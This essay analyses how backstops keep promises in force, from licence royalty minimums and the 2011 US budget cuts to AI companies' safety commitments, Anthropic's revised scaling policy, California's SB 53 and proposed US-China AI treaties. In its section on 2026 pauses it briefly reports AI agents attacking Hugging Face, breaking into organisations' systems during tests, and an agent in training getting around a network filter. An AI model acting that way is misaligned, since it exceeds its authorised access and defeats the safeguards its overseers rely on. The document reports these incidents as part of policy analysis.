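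She criticises the Uniform Commercial Code for blurring the two, because under it courts interpret a contract in light of how the parties have behaved. Suppose the inventor accepts $45,000 in a bad year as a favour. If a court might later treat $45,000 as the agreed minimum, the favour is risky, and next time the inventor will insist on the full $50,000. The grain tribunals avoid this by refusing to let past conduct override an explicit written term. Grain traders have an unusually standardised business and judges from their own trade, so their preference for strictness may not suit every industry. But a licensor in any industry can safely accept less in a bad year by using a clause like Law Insider's, which keeps the minimum enforceable in later years.

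### A promise to AI systems

AI developers may soon want to make promises to AI systems, such as offering a model something it wants in return for honest information about its goals or help with safety research. The model would have good reason to doubt the offer, since developers regularly test models with invented situations and control most of what the models see. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) is a sample policy for an imaginary company, MAGMA. The company would mark certain statements with special tags and promise never to lie within them, with two narrow exceptions.

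The policy also contains a vague promise supported by a precise one. MAGMA "broadly intends" to compensate AI systems for any harm they suffer by helping the company and humanity, if it can do so without significantly harming its other interests. The policy leaves open what counts as harm to an AI system, and whether the concept applies at all. But MAGMA firmly promises to save the weights (trained parameters) of every system it deploys, unless the models ask it not to. When it deceives a model in a test, it will also keep the conversation, so that it can later return to the system as it was when it made its choice.

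Keeping the weights protects the vague promise of compensation, since a company can't compensate a system it has deleted. It is also much easier to check than an intention. It is not quite a backstop, because it applies from the start and not only if MAGMA fails to compensate anyone. The draft also sets no consequence for losing the weights, and it requires public quarterly reports on the use of the tags but no similar report on compensation.

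Forethought worries that a list of specific commitments could suggest that the company will do no more than it lists. This could become true if staff came to read the list "as a license to do whatever they want within their boundaries". For example, an engineer who has saved the weights may feel that the company has dealt with compensation. To counter this, the draft repeats the general aim and recommends that a real policy state how firmly the company is committed to each item and what it would take to change it, which the sample does not yet do.

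An earlier proposal, Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, is more ambitious about compensation. A company would promise that if it later found out that an AI system had knowingly acted against its own interests to help the company, the company would try to share enough of the benefit that the system did not regret helping. The proposal also calls for companies to save the weights and, ideally, the conversations. The promise gives the saved data a clearer purpose, because staff could at least ask whether they had saved enough to work out what a particular system had lost.

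No court would enforce either promise for a model, so both depend on the company's concern for its reputation. Baker and colleagues point out that their economic model also works with a series of workers who each stay for one period, provided that each learns how the firm treated the others. Successive AI models are in a similar position, and Forethought's draft would give them that history. MAGMA would try to include internal records of the policy in the data it uses to train new models, and it promises not to remove evidence of its own violations. But MAGMA would choose the data, so a model would have to judge whether the history was genuine, though inventing years of convincing public discussion would be hard.

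### Keeping the minimum from becoming the target

Employees paid according to a measure have often improved the measure without doing what the company wanted. Baker and colleagues describe how H.J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers made earnings grow steadily by shifting shipment dates and paying for services in advance. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs, and some talked customers into repairs they didn't need.

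Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, avoided much of this by paying workers for each piece they made and adding a bonus based on managers' judgment of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. In a typical year, the bonus made up half of a worker's pay.

The model gives a rough guide to how much weight a number should carry. Let *b* be the share of a contribution's value that the trusted, informal bonus covers, and *σ²* the variance of the measure's distortion, meaning how unevenly the measure responds to useful effort. The best enforceable bonus, as a share of the contribution's value, is

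(1 − *b*)/(1 + *σ²*).

Suppose on half the days effort raises the measured result twice as much as it raises the real contribution, and on the other half it doesn't affect the measure at all. Then *σ²* is 1. Without an informal bonus, the enforceable bonus should cover half of the contribution. If the informal bonus covers 60%, the enforceable one should cover 20%.

The Haifa study, in which a small fine was worse than none, does not necessarily conflict with this, because the centres gave parents no reason to expect anything beyond the fine. If a measure tracks conduct too poorly to justify more than a small automatic consequence, the contract should state that a heavier one can follow after someone reviews the conduct itself. This also keeps parties from treating the minimum as a safe harbour.

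How the parties introduce a minimum also matters. The students in Zurich resented a floor that their partner had picked for them, whereas the parents of Asnières had helped design theirs and knew what it was for. The inventor could propose the minimum as a standard term at the start of negotiations and offer a minimum of her own in return, such as a deadline for delivering working drawings. If she demands it after a quarrel, the manufacturer is more likely to do only the minimum.

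Managers should avoid paying or praising staff for reaching the backstop. If the manufacturer gives its sales director a bonus when royalties reach $50,000, she is likely to stop there, even though the licence requires best efforts. The manufacturer would do better to reward her for total lamp sales and have its lawyers handle the minimum.

For a policy like MAGMA's, someone has to answer for the broad aim as well as the specific tasks. A revised version might read:

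> The Company intends to compensate AI systems for harm they suffer by helping it. Saving their weights makes compensation possible but does not count as compensation. The Company shall save the weights of every model it deploys, unless the model asks it not to. Each year the Compensation Officer shall publish the cases the Company considered, what it did in each and why. If the Reviewer has not approved a procedure for compensation by 31 December 2028, the Company shall pay $10 million into a fund that it may use only for compensation. The payment falls due again each year, at twice the previous amount, until the Reviewer approves a procedure.

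The engineer learns from the second sentence that more must be done after the weights are saved, and the annual list would expose a company that never considered a case. The Reviewer, who should come from outside the company, keeps it from meeting the deadline with an empty document. Because the money remains available for its purpose, a mistaken refusal would do limited harm. A flat $10 million a year could become the price of never finishing the procedure, much as 10 shekels became the price of a late pick-up. Doubling the payment each year makes delay increasingly expensive, and the fifth payment would be $160 million.

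## Keeping promises and their backstops in force

MAGMA's penalty for not having a compensation procedure doubles with each payment, so the fifth payment would be $160 million. But the promise is in a company policy, so the directors could also vote to delete it. Suppose deleting it would cost MAGMA $50 million in bad publicity. If the directors consider only the next payment, they will pay $10 million, $20 million and $40 million, then delete the promise before the fourth payment of $80 million. Once a penalty exceeds the cost of changing the rule, increasing the penalty only gives the company more reason to change the rule.

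A backstop is most at risk just before it takes effect, because that is when the party it binds has the most to gain from changing it. In a contract, the other party can usually refuse the change. The inventor doesn't have to give up her minimum royalty just because the manufacturer had a bad year. But if both parties dislike a backstop, they can agree to drop it, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with the AGI clause.

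### The automatic budget cuts

In 2011 the US Congress deliberately created a backstop that both parties would dislike. After a long fight over the federal debt, it passed the Budget Control Act, which limited annual spending for ten years. The Act also set up a committee with equal numbers of senators and representatives to find at least another $1.5 trillion in savings. If the committee's work produced no savings, automatic cuts worth $1.2 trillion would begin in January 2013.

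According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* (2015), lower interest payments on the debt counted for 18% of the total. That left $984 billion to cut over nine years, or about $109 billion a year, split equally between defence and other programmes. Republicans generally wanted to protect defence and Democrats much of the rest, so each party had something to lose.

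The trigger worked well. The Act gave the committee until 23 November 2011 to vote on a plan, according to Budget Counsel's *Budget Control Act of 2011*. Two days earlier, its leaders announced that they could not agree, and nobody disputed that the cuts were now due.

On 1 January 2013, the day before the cuts were to start, Congress postponed them by two months and reduced the first year's total to about $85 billion. They began in March. Defence programmes lost 7.8% of the spending covered by the limits and other programmes lost 5%. The Act capped the cut to Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people, at 2%. In December Congress restored $45 billion of spending for 2014 and $18 billion for 2015. The 2014 sum was about half of what the automatic cuts would have taken from that year's limits. Congress raised the limits again in 2015, 2018 and 2019. The 2018 law allowed about $1,208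 billion for that year, more than the $1,156 billion Congress had set for it in 2011, before any automatic cuts.

A backstop that hurts both sides can push them towards a deal, but it also gives them both a reason to remove it. Democrats and Republicans found it easier to agree on softening the cuts than on the savings the cuts were supposed to force.

Still, the backstop had some effect. The cuts did begin, and Congress paid for the relief it granted in 2013 with other savings, though some of these were weak. In the January law, half the savings came from letting people move retirement savings into accounts on which they pay tax sooner. In the December law, Congress extended the cuts to Medicare and similar programmes by two years, to 2023, so it offset part of the extra spending in 2014 by promising that a later Congress would make cuts.

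Enough members of Congress cared about the deficit to insist that relief be paid for, but almost nobody wanted to defend the automatic cuts. A backstop will probably last longer if somebody with influence gains from keeping it. Environmental groups and companies that sold waste treatment, for example, defended the landfill bans of 1984.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the US government on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed a year later. The companies agreed to no penalties for breaking the commitments, and the government set up no way to monitor compliance. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it was unclear how forceful the promises would be without legislation.

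Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and disagreed on almost a quarter. The whole group then discussed those cases and settled on a score for each.

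The average company scored about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right. Three companies met two of the three indicators and the other two can have met at most one, so the average is no higher than 17%.)

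These scores depend as much on what companies disclose as on what they do. A company that guards its model weights carefully may say little about it, because the details would help a thief. The scoring is also generous in places, with many companies receiving full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they make no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

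The Biden administration, which had received the companies' commitments and said it would keep reminding them of their responsibilities, also left office in January 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Nobody cancelled the commitments, but the officials who had obtained them were no longer there to ask about them.

A precise promise can be as hard to enforce as a vague one if outsiders can't check whether it was kept. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, the leaders of the team doing this research resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised computing power. Outsiders had no records they could use to check that report.

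The figure was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a fifth of only what OpenAI had secured "to date". If OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023 and doubled that number every year, a fifth would be 20,000 chips, which would be only 2.5% of its total by 2026.

A missed date is much easier to see. In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would release a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May with no new version, as a watchdog group called the Midas Project pointed out, and xAI didn't publish the framework until August. Because xAI had attached no consequence to missing the deadline, it suffered only some bad press.

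### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, came closer to a full backstop. It consisted of if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would stop if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote in the original text that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

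The promise had an exception that, in the first version, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless and clearly bad developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic could do so if a competitor had reached one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the exception was in a footnote and that many people thought the promise was unconditional.

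Anthropic also changed some requirements soon after missing them or shortly before they applied. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first had to meet its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. There were reasonable arguments for both changes, but outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a convenient one when the company decides alone.

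On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause.

| | Before February 2026 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a dangerous model aren't ready | Anthropic pauses, unless a competitor is reaching the same capability without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic decides, but has promised to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors have better control of the risk |
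| Safeguards for much more capable models | Required, though mostly undefined | Recommended for the whole industry; Anthropic has its own public goals, which aren't binding |
| Reports | On each model's capabilities and safeguards | On the overall risk from its models, every three to six months |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had found the capability levels more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the tests no longer show whether the risk is low or high. Laboratory trials take so long that newer models come out before they are finished. Some of the strongest security measures may be impossible without help from governments, which have been slow to act.

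The main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could be so expensive. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one of the company's directors described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew do this because he expected to change his mind.

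Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and that a report of unacceptable risk would alarm people less than a pause would. They came to prefer the new policy because they thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that it was better to say so.

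The argument about competition is a good reason not to promise a long pause regardless of what competitors do, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to reverse the default. Under the old policy, the company would have had to pause or tell the public that a competitor's behaviour justified going on. It had said it would also press the US government to regulate if it went on. Now it has promised to delay only if it has strong evidence about its competitors, which it admits it will often lack. Suppose it has four relevant competitors and is 80% sure that each has strong safeguards. If those judgments are independent, it is only 41% sure that all four do, so the promise to delay wouldn't apply.

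The new policy does contain one useful check. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk other developers would create anyway. In April 2026 the company also gave the trust power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

The change soon mattered. One threshold in the policy concerns AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had determined that this threshold was met. The company based this determination on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

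Meanwhile, researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had studied Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though Anthropic's redactions limited the detail they could publish.

The old policy required Anthropic either to have much stronger safeguards in place or to pause once a threshold like this was reached, unless it used its exception. Now reaching one mainly means pursuing goals the company has set for itself.

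### Pauses without a trigger

Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work in 2026, though no fixed trigger required it. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had stopped training its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended external cybersecurity evaluations and some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, after an agent in training got around a network filter, OpenAI paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools.

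On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a further delay, which was voluntary. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

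These pauses are good evidence that a promise without a precise trigger can still affect what a company does. They also weaken the claim that competition prevents one company from slowing down. Investors did not seem alarmed, either. The company's shares were up 8% after the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, though shares move for many reasons.

But each company chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI's September incident came about three weeks after it restarted its largest training run. Outsiders can't tell whether it restarted too early or whether no reasonable safeguards would have caught the problem, because OpenAI had not committed in advance to a test it had to pass before restarting. In September it said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Anthropic, similarly, may extend its delay if it isn't satisfied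 in January.

News reports differed even on the scope of Anthropic's pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas Mathur describes a delay in training. A backstop has to specify which activity stops, although an announcement can be ambiguous.

The timing also helped, because Anthropic had just raised a great deal of money by listing its shares and OpenAI had recently paused too. A binding promise would be most useful when a company is short of money and losing to a competitor, since it might then judge the same risks differently.

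### Making a change harder

A common protection is to require a supermajority. Suppose a company has seven directors, and each independently has a 70% chance of wanting to drop a backstop. The change passes 87% of the time if a simple majority is enough, but only 33% of the time if six of the seven must agree. But directors are rarely independent. If a competitor's new model frightens all of them, they will vote together and the higher threshold will make little difference. Requiring consent from someone who doesn't share their reasons for wanting the change is more useful. Anthropic's board has to consult the trust before it changes the scaling policy, but doesn't need the trust's consent.

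A notice period is simpler because nobody has to judge the change. The company announces it, and the old rule stays in force for a fixed time. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. If it had been required to give a year's notice, its promise to pause would have lasted until February 2027 and so would still have applied when the company announced in November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic would then have had to show that the required safeguards were ready, publicly invoke its exception, or pause. But the notice period has to be longer than the company can forecast. Otherwise, a company that expects to reach a threshold in eighteen months can give a year's notice and be free of the promise before then.

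Money held by a third party can survive a change in a company's policy because the company no longer controls it. Before they dig, American coal companies must post a bond large enough for the government to restore the land if they don't. Regulators release the bond in stages as the company restores the land. Some states accepted a large company's own guarantee instead of a bond, which proved risky when several of the biggest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

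OpenAI could have protected its 20% pledge in a similar way, by paying a cloud company in advance for a fixed number of chip-hours that only its safety researchers could use. Any hours left over at the end of each year would have gone to universities. Nobody would then have had to rely on former employees to learn whether the team received its share.

A promise to pause is harder to secure with a deposit. Suppose a company would gain $3 billion by releasing a model it had promised to hold back. If the decider catches 80% of breaches and wrongly penalises 5% of compliant companies, the penalty inequality requires a deposit of at least $4 billion. A few companies could afford that, but most of their investors would object to leaving so much money idle.

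Parties can also give an outsider the right to enforce the promise, which helps protect it if both of them later want to drop it. Suppose the inventor and the manufacturer agree that part of each year's minimum royalty will go to a technical school, and the school hires a teacher, relying on the money. In American and English law, once an intended beneficiary has relied on such a promise, the parties generally can't cancel it without the beneficiary's consent unless the contract allows them to. An AI company could likewise give a university or a charity a contractual right to the company's safety funding. The risk is that the outsider could refuse to let the company correct an honest mistake in the contract, or ask to be paid for agreeing.

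### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they are implementing it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $1 million every twelve minutes, so the publicity around a case would probably worry the company more than the fine.

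The law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission. A company therefore has a reason to promise less in the document that the state can enforce. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and describes its scaling policy as voluntary. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally.

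An early dispute was over vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework seemed to require for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also act independently for long periods. When a law requires a company to follow its own framework, somebody still has to decide what the framework means. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have been made public by early December.

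The law could also change. Anthropic supported SB 53, which Amodei lists among the sacrifices it has made for safety. But in 2026 it gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law, which is one of Calvin's complaints. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and was not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing. The public would be better protected if Congress replaced state laws with stronger national rules, but if it overrode them and then enforced little, companies would escape their obligations even with their frameworks unchanged.

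### Leaving room to revise

A policy that nobody can change also has problems, because it can become outdated and its mistakes can't be fixed. When Anthropic wrote its first scaling policy, its models mostly answered questions in a chat window. By 2026 they could use computers and work through long tasks without help. Some of the original requirements were precise but turned out to be poorly chosen. The company had promised to test with a sixfold safety margin, measured in computing power, before a model could reach a dangerous level. It later admitted that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods. Strict compliance would have meant publishing numbers that its researchers didn't trust.

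Flexible goals can also produce results. Anthropic made a non-binding promise to build, by January 2027, a system that finds ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it finished in October. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, but it had published the goal and the date in advance, so a failure would have been visible.

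Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and delaying all those changes equally would be a mistake. A company could let itself tighten a rule immediately but require a year's wait before loosening one. The April 2026 change that strengthened the trust would then have taken effect at once, but Anthropic would have had to wait a year to remove the promise to pause.

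Other changes are harder to classify. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to "better track the threat model of concern", which could make it stricter for some models and looser for others. An outside reviewer could classify such changes, treating any doubtful one as a loosening. The company should also be unable to loosen a rule for a model it is already training, because otherwise it could wait for a bad test result and then dispute the test.

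A drafter can still allow quick relief in an emergency if the relief ends automatically. When the pandemic began in 2020, the Federal Reserve let large banks leave government bonds and their deposits at the Fed out of the leverage ratio for one year. The banks lobbied for an extension, but the Fed let the exemption expire on 31 March 2021. To lower the ratio permanently four years later, regulators had to publish a proposal, accept comments and vote.

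## Backstops in proposed agreements between states on AI

American regulators can change the leverage ratio by a vote, and banks have to comply, but nobody has that power over the United States and China. A backstop to a promise between them would so have to be part of the agreement itself, and so far the two governments have agreed on very little about AI that anyone could check.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a separate channel for handling serious incidents. The dialogue would meet by November, according to a White House announcement reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share,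 according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Neither government seems to have announced a meeting of the AI dialogue by early December. They did announce a meeting of a new Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their silence about AI is therefore some evidence that no session took place, though officials may have met privately. Officials had already discussed AI during trade talks before the summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Either government could also claim that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November was enough, since nobody had defined what would count. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to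 steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention the dialogue.

After Shenzhen, the American side announced more promises with few details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Under Bessent's wording, an officer who approved every machine recommendation within seconds would still be "involved". Trump also announced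 "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not describe them or say when the two governments would negotiate them.

The incident channel would be the easiest of these promises to make precise. In mid-November the two countries were still establishing it, according to Bessent in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that it could be triggered when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other systems in either country. The governments could add a deadline for warning each other, such as 24 hours after one of them learns of the break-in. But Triolo points out that each would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise, a government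 could honestly fail to give a warning because no company had told it about the incident.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That trigger is closer to what they care about, but it comes late, because the country with the hospital would probably know about the shutdown before the other country called.

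### Three proposals

Researchers have drafted much more ambitious agreements. The plain-English treaty mentioned earlier is an appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. He models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network. The United States and eight allies would found and pay for a single project to build AGI and hire one or more companies to do the work. Members would stop training the most powerful models outside the project. Non-members could be "in good standing" if they respected the same limit on training and did not attack members. In return, they would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

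In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. They think both countries are needed because, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

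In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they reach a large fraction of world output.

| Proposal | Vague duties | Commitments that someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's project | Build AI that is "broadly beneficial to society"; give other countries a "fair share of newly-valuable resources" | No training run above 10²⁷ operations without approval; half of the computing power on US territory; 10% of equity for countries in good standing |
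| The halt by Scher and colleagues | Continue until developers can build superintelligence safely; restrict research that advances towards it | No training run above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| The Windfall Clause | Use the money for the common good | A share of profits above a set fraction of world output |

The Windfall Clause has the clearest trigger. World output is about $120 trillion a year. Suppose a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of that, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on anything higher. If it earned $2 trillion, it would give away about $171 billion. A handful of companies already earn around 0.1% of world output, so a company could reach the lowest threshold without AI having transformed the economy, but at a rate of 1% it would owe little. The expected cost of the promise is also low if a company makes it early, while a windfall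 is unlikely. The clause's weakness is that it counts only profits, and a company that spends everything it earns on the next data centre may have none.

MacAskill's draft backs up a vague event with a precise date. Its arrangements are temporary, and members must replace them within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived, but a deadlocked committee couldn't postpone the deadline beyond 2045. However, the draft sets no consequence for missing the deadline. Intelsat's founding agreement of 1964 aimed for permanent arrangements by January 1970, but they didn't take effect until February 1973. Until then, the temporary arrangements, which favoured the United States, stayed in force.

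A different proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is closer to a backstop. When AI crosses defined capability thresholds, the United States would pause the most advanced development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. The length of the pause is easy to check, but the talks would also need a deadline and a default outcome. Otherwise they could continue without achieving their aim, as those under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have. Forethought is unsure whether the enforcement and the technical details would work.

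Scher and colleagues specify what states may not train much more precisely than when the halt ends. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. If ending the halt required both to agree, a disagreement would leave it in force, which is the right default for people who fear an irreversible mistake. The outline also lists consequences for violations, ranging from visa bans and sanctions to disrupting a forbidden project "if needed". A government considering a violation would want to know which of these to expect.

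### What inspectors could check

The limits in the two treaties differ by a factor of a thousand, which largely determines how hard they are to verify. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, completes about 10²¹ operations in 29 days. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the limits correspond to buildings with very different power demands.

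| Training run | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations (Scher and colleagues require approval) | 10 | 14 kilowatts, about a dozen American homes |
| 10²⁴ operations (Scher and colleagues ban anything larger) | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts, more than a thousand homes |
| 10²⁷ operations (MacAskill requires approval) | 1,000,000 | 1.4 gigawatts, more than a million homes |

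A site that uses 1.4 gigawatts is hard to hide, because satellites can photograph its buildings and cooling equipment, and inspectors can trace its power supply. A thousand chips would fit into an ordinary commercial building, and a patient developer could instead use a hundred for about ten months. To find a cluster that small, inspectors would need to know where the chips went after they left the factory.

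That is feasible for new chips, because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips and the machines that produce them. For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would combine intelligence work with sales records, power data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one side demands to look inside a particular site. No government runs such a system on the necessary scale today.

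Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres outside China, for example, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on those data centres. An inspector outside a data centre also can't easily tell whether it is training a new model, which the halt might forbid, or running an old one, which it would allow. The inspector would need access to the hardware or its records to find out, and governments that use the same chips for intelligence work will be reluctant to give that access.

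Research is the hardest thing to check. A better training method can be a few pages of mathematics, and Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden work. Better methods also weaken a fixed limit on computing power over time, as with the EU's threshold. Their low limit leaves more room for such improvements than MacAskill's does. Under his, a country could train a model with several hundred times the computing power that Scher and colleagues would ban and still be in good standing.

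Governments could probably verify MacAskill's limit now if the owners of the largest data centres cooperated. The lower limits protect better against a surprise, but governments would first have to spend years searching for chips. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, which seems sensible. Each new limit should take effect only when inspectors can enforce it, because otherwise only the most honest country will obey it.

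### Who would control the votes

In MacAskill's proposed treaty, members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country is in good standing, how to enforce the agreement and whether to amend it. Votes would depend on equity. The United States would own 52%, the eight other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no vote.

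Suppose companies buy the whole 23%, and the non-member countries in good standing don't vote. Then only 67% of the shares carry votes. If the treaty requires two-thirds of those, the United States has 78% and can decide everything alone. If it requires two-thirds of all shares, the United States needs the support of practically every other founder, because the nine founders together hold 67% and need 66.7%. The draft doesn't specify which threshold applies. Under the first, the United States would lose its two-thirds only if other countries bought more than 11 of the 23 percentage points.

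In MacAskill's summary of his plan, major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade five others. The treaty text omits this safeguard, which is presumably an oversight in a document he presents as work in progress. In a signed treaty, the omission could let one government decide which countries lose their benefits. The test for good standing makes this easier because it excludes countries that have carried out cyberattacks or taken "other aggressive action" against members. A government that wanted to save money could apply that phrase to a trade dispute.

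### When one party no longer needs the others

A better voting rule may not help if AI makes one country so strong that it can ignore the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the difficulty of later enforcing promises to share benefits as one of the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI.

Suppose sharing the benefits costs the leading country $60 billion a year. While it depends on chip-making machines from the Netherlands and Japan, losing access to them might cost it $300 billion a year, so it has good reason to keep sharing. If its AI systems later help it build its own machines, losing that access would cost it nothing, and the penalty still written in the treaty would no longer give it a reason to share.

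Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by trying to stop every country before it gets that far. As long as the halt works, the United States and China can still hurt each other. But a country that cheated in secret might become too strong to punish, which is another argument for low limits.

MacAskill would let the project go ahead but give the other founders two physical safeguards. Data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine agreed. These safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once it has AGI. Neither appears in his treaty text.

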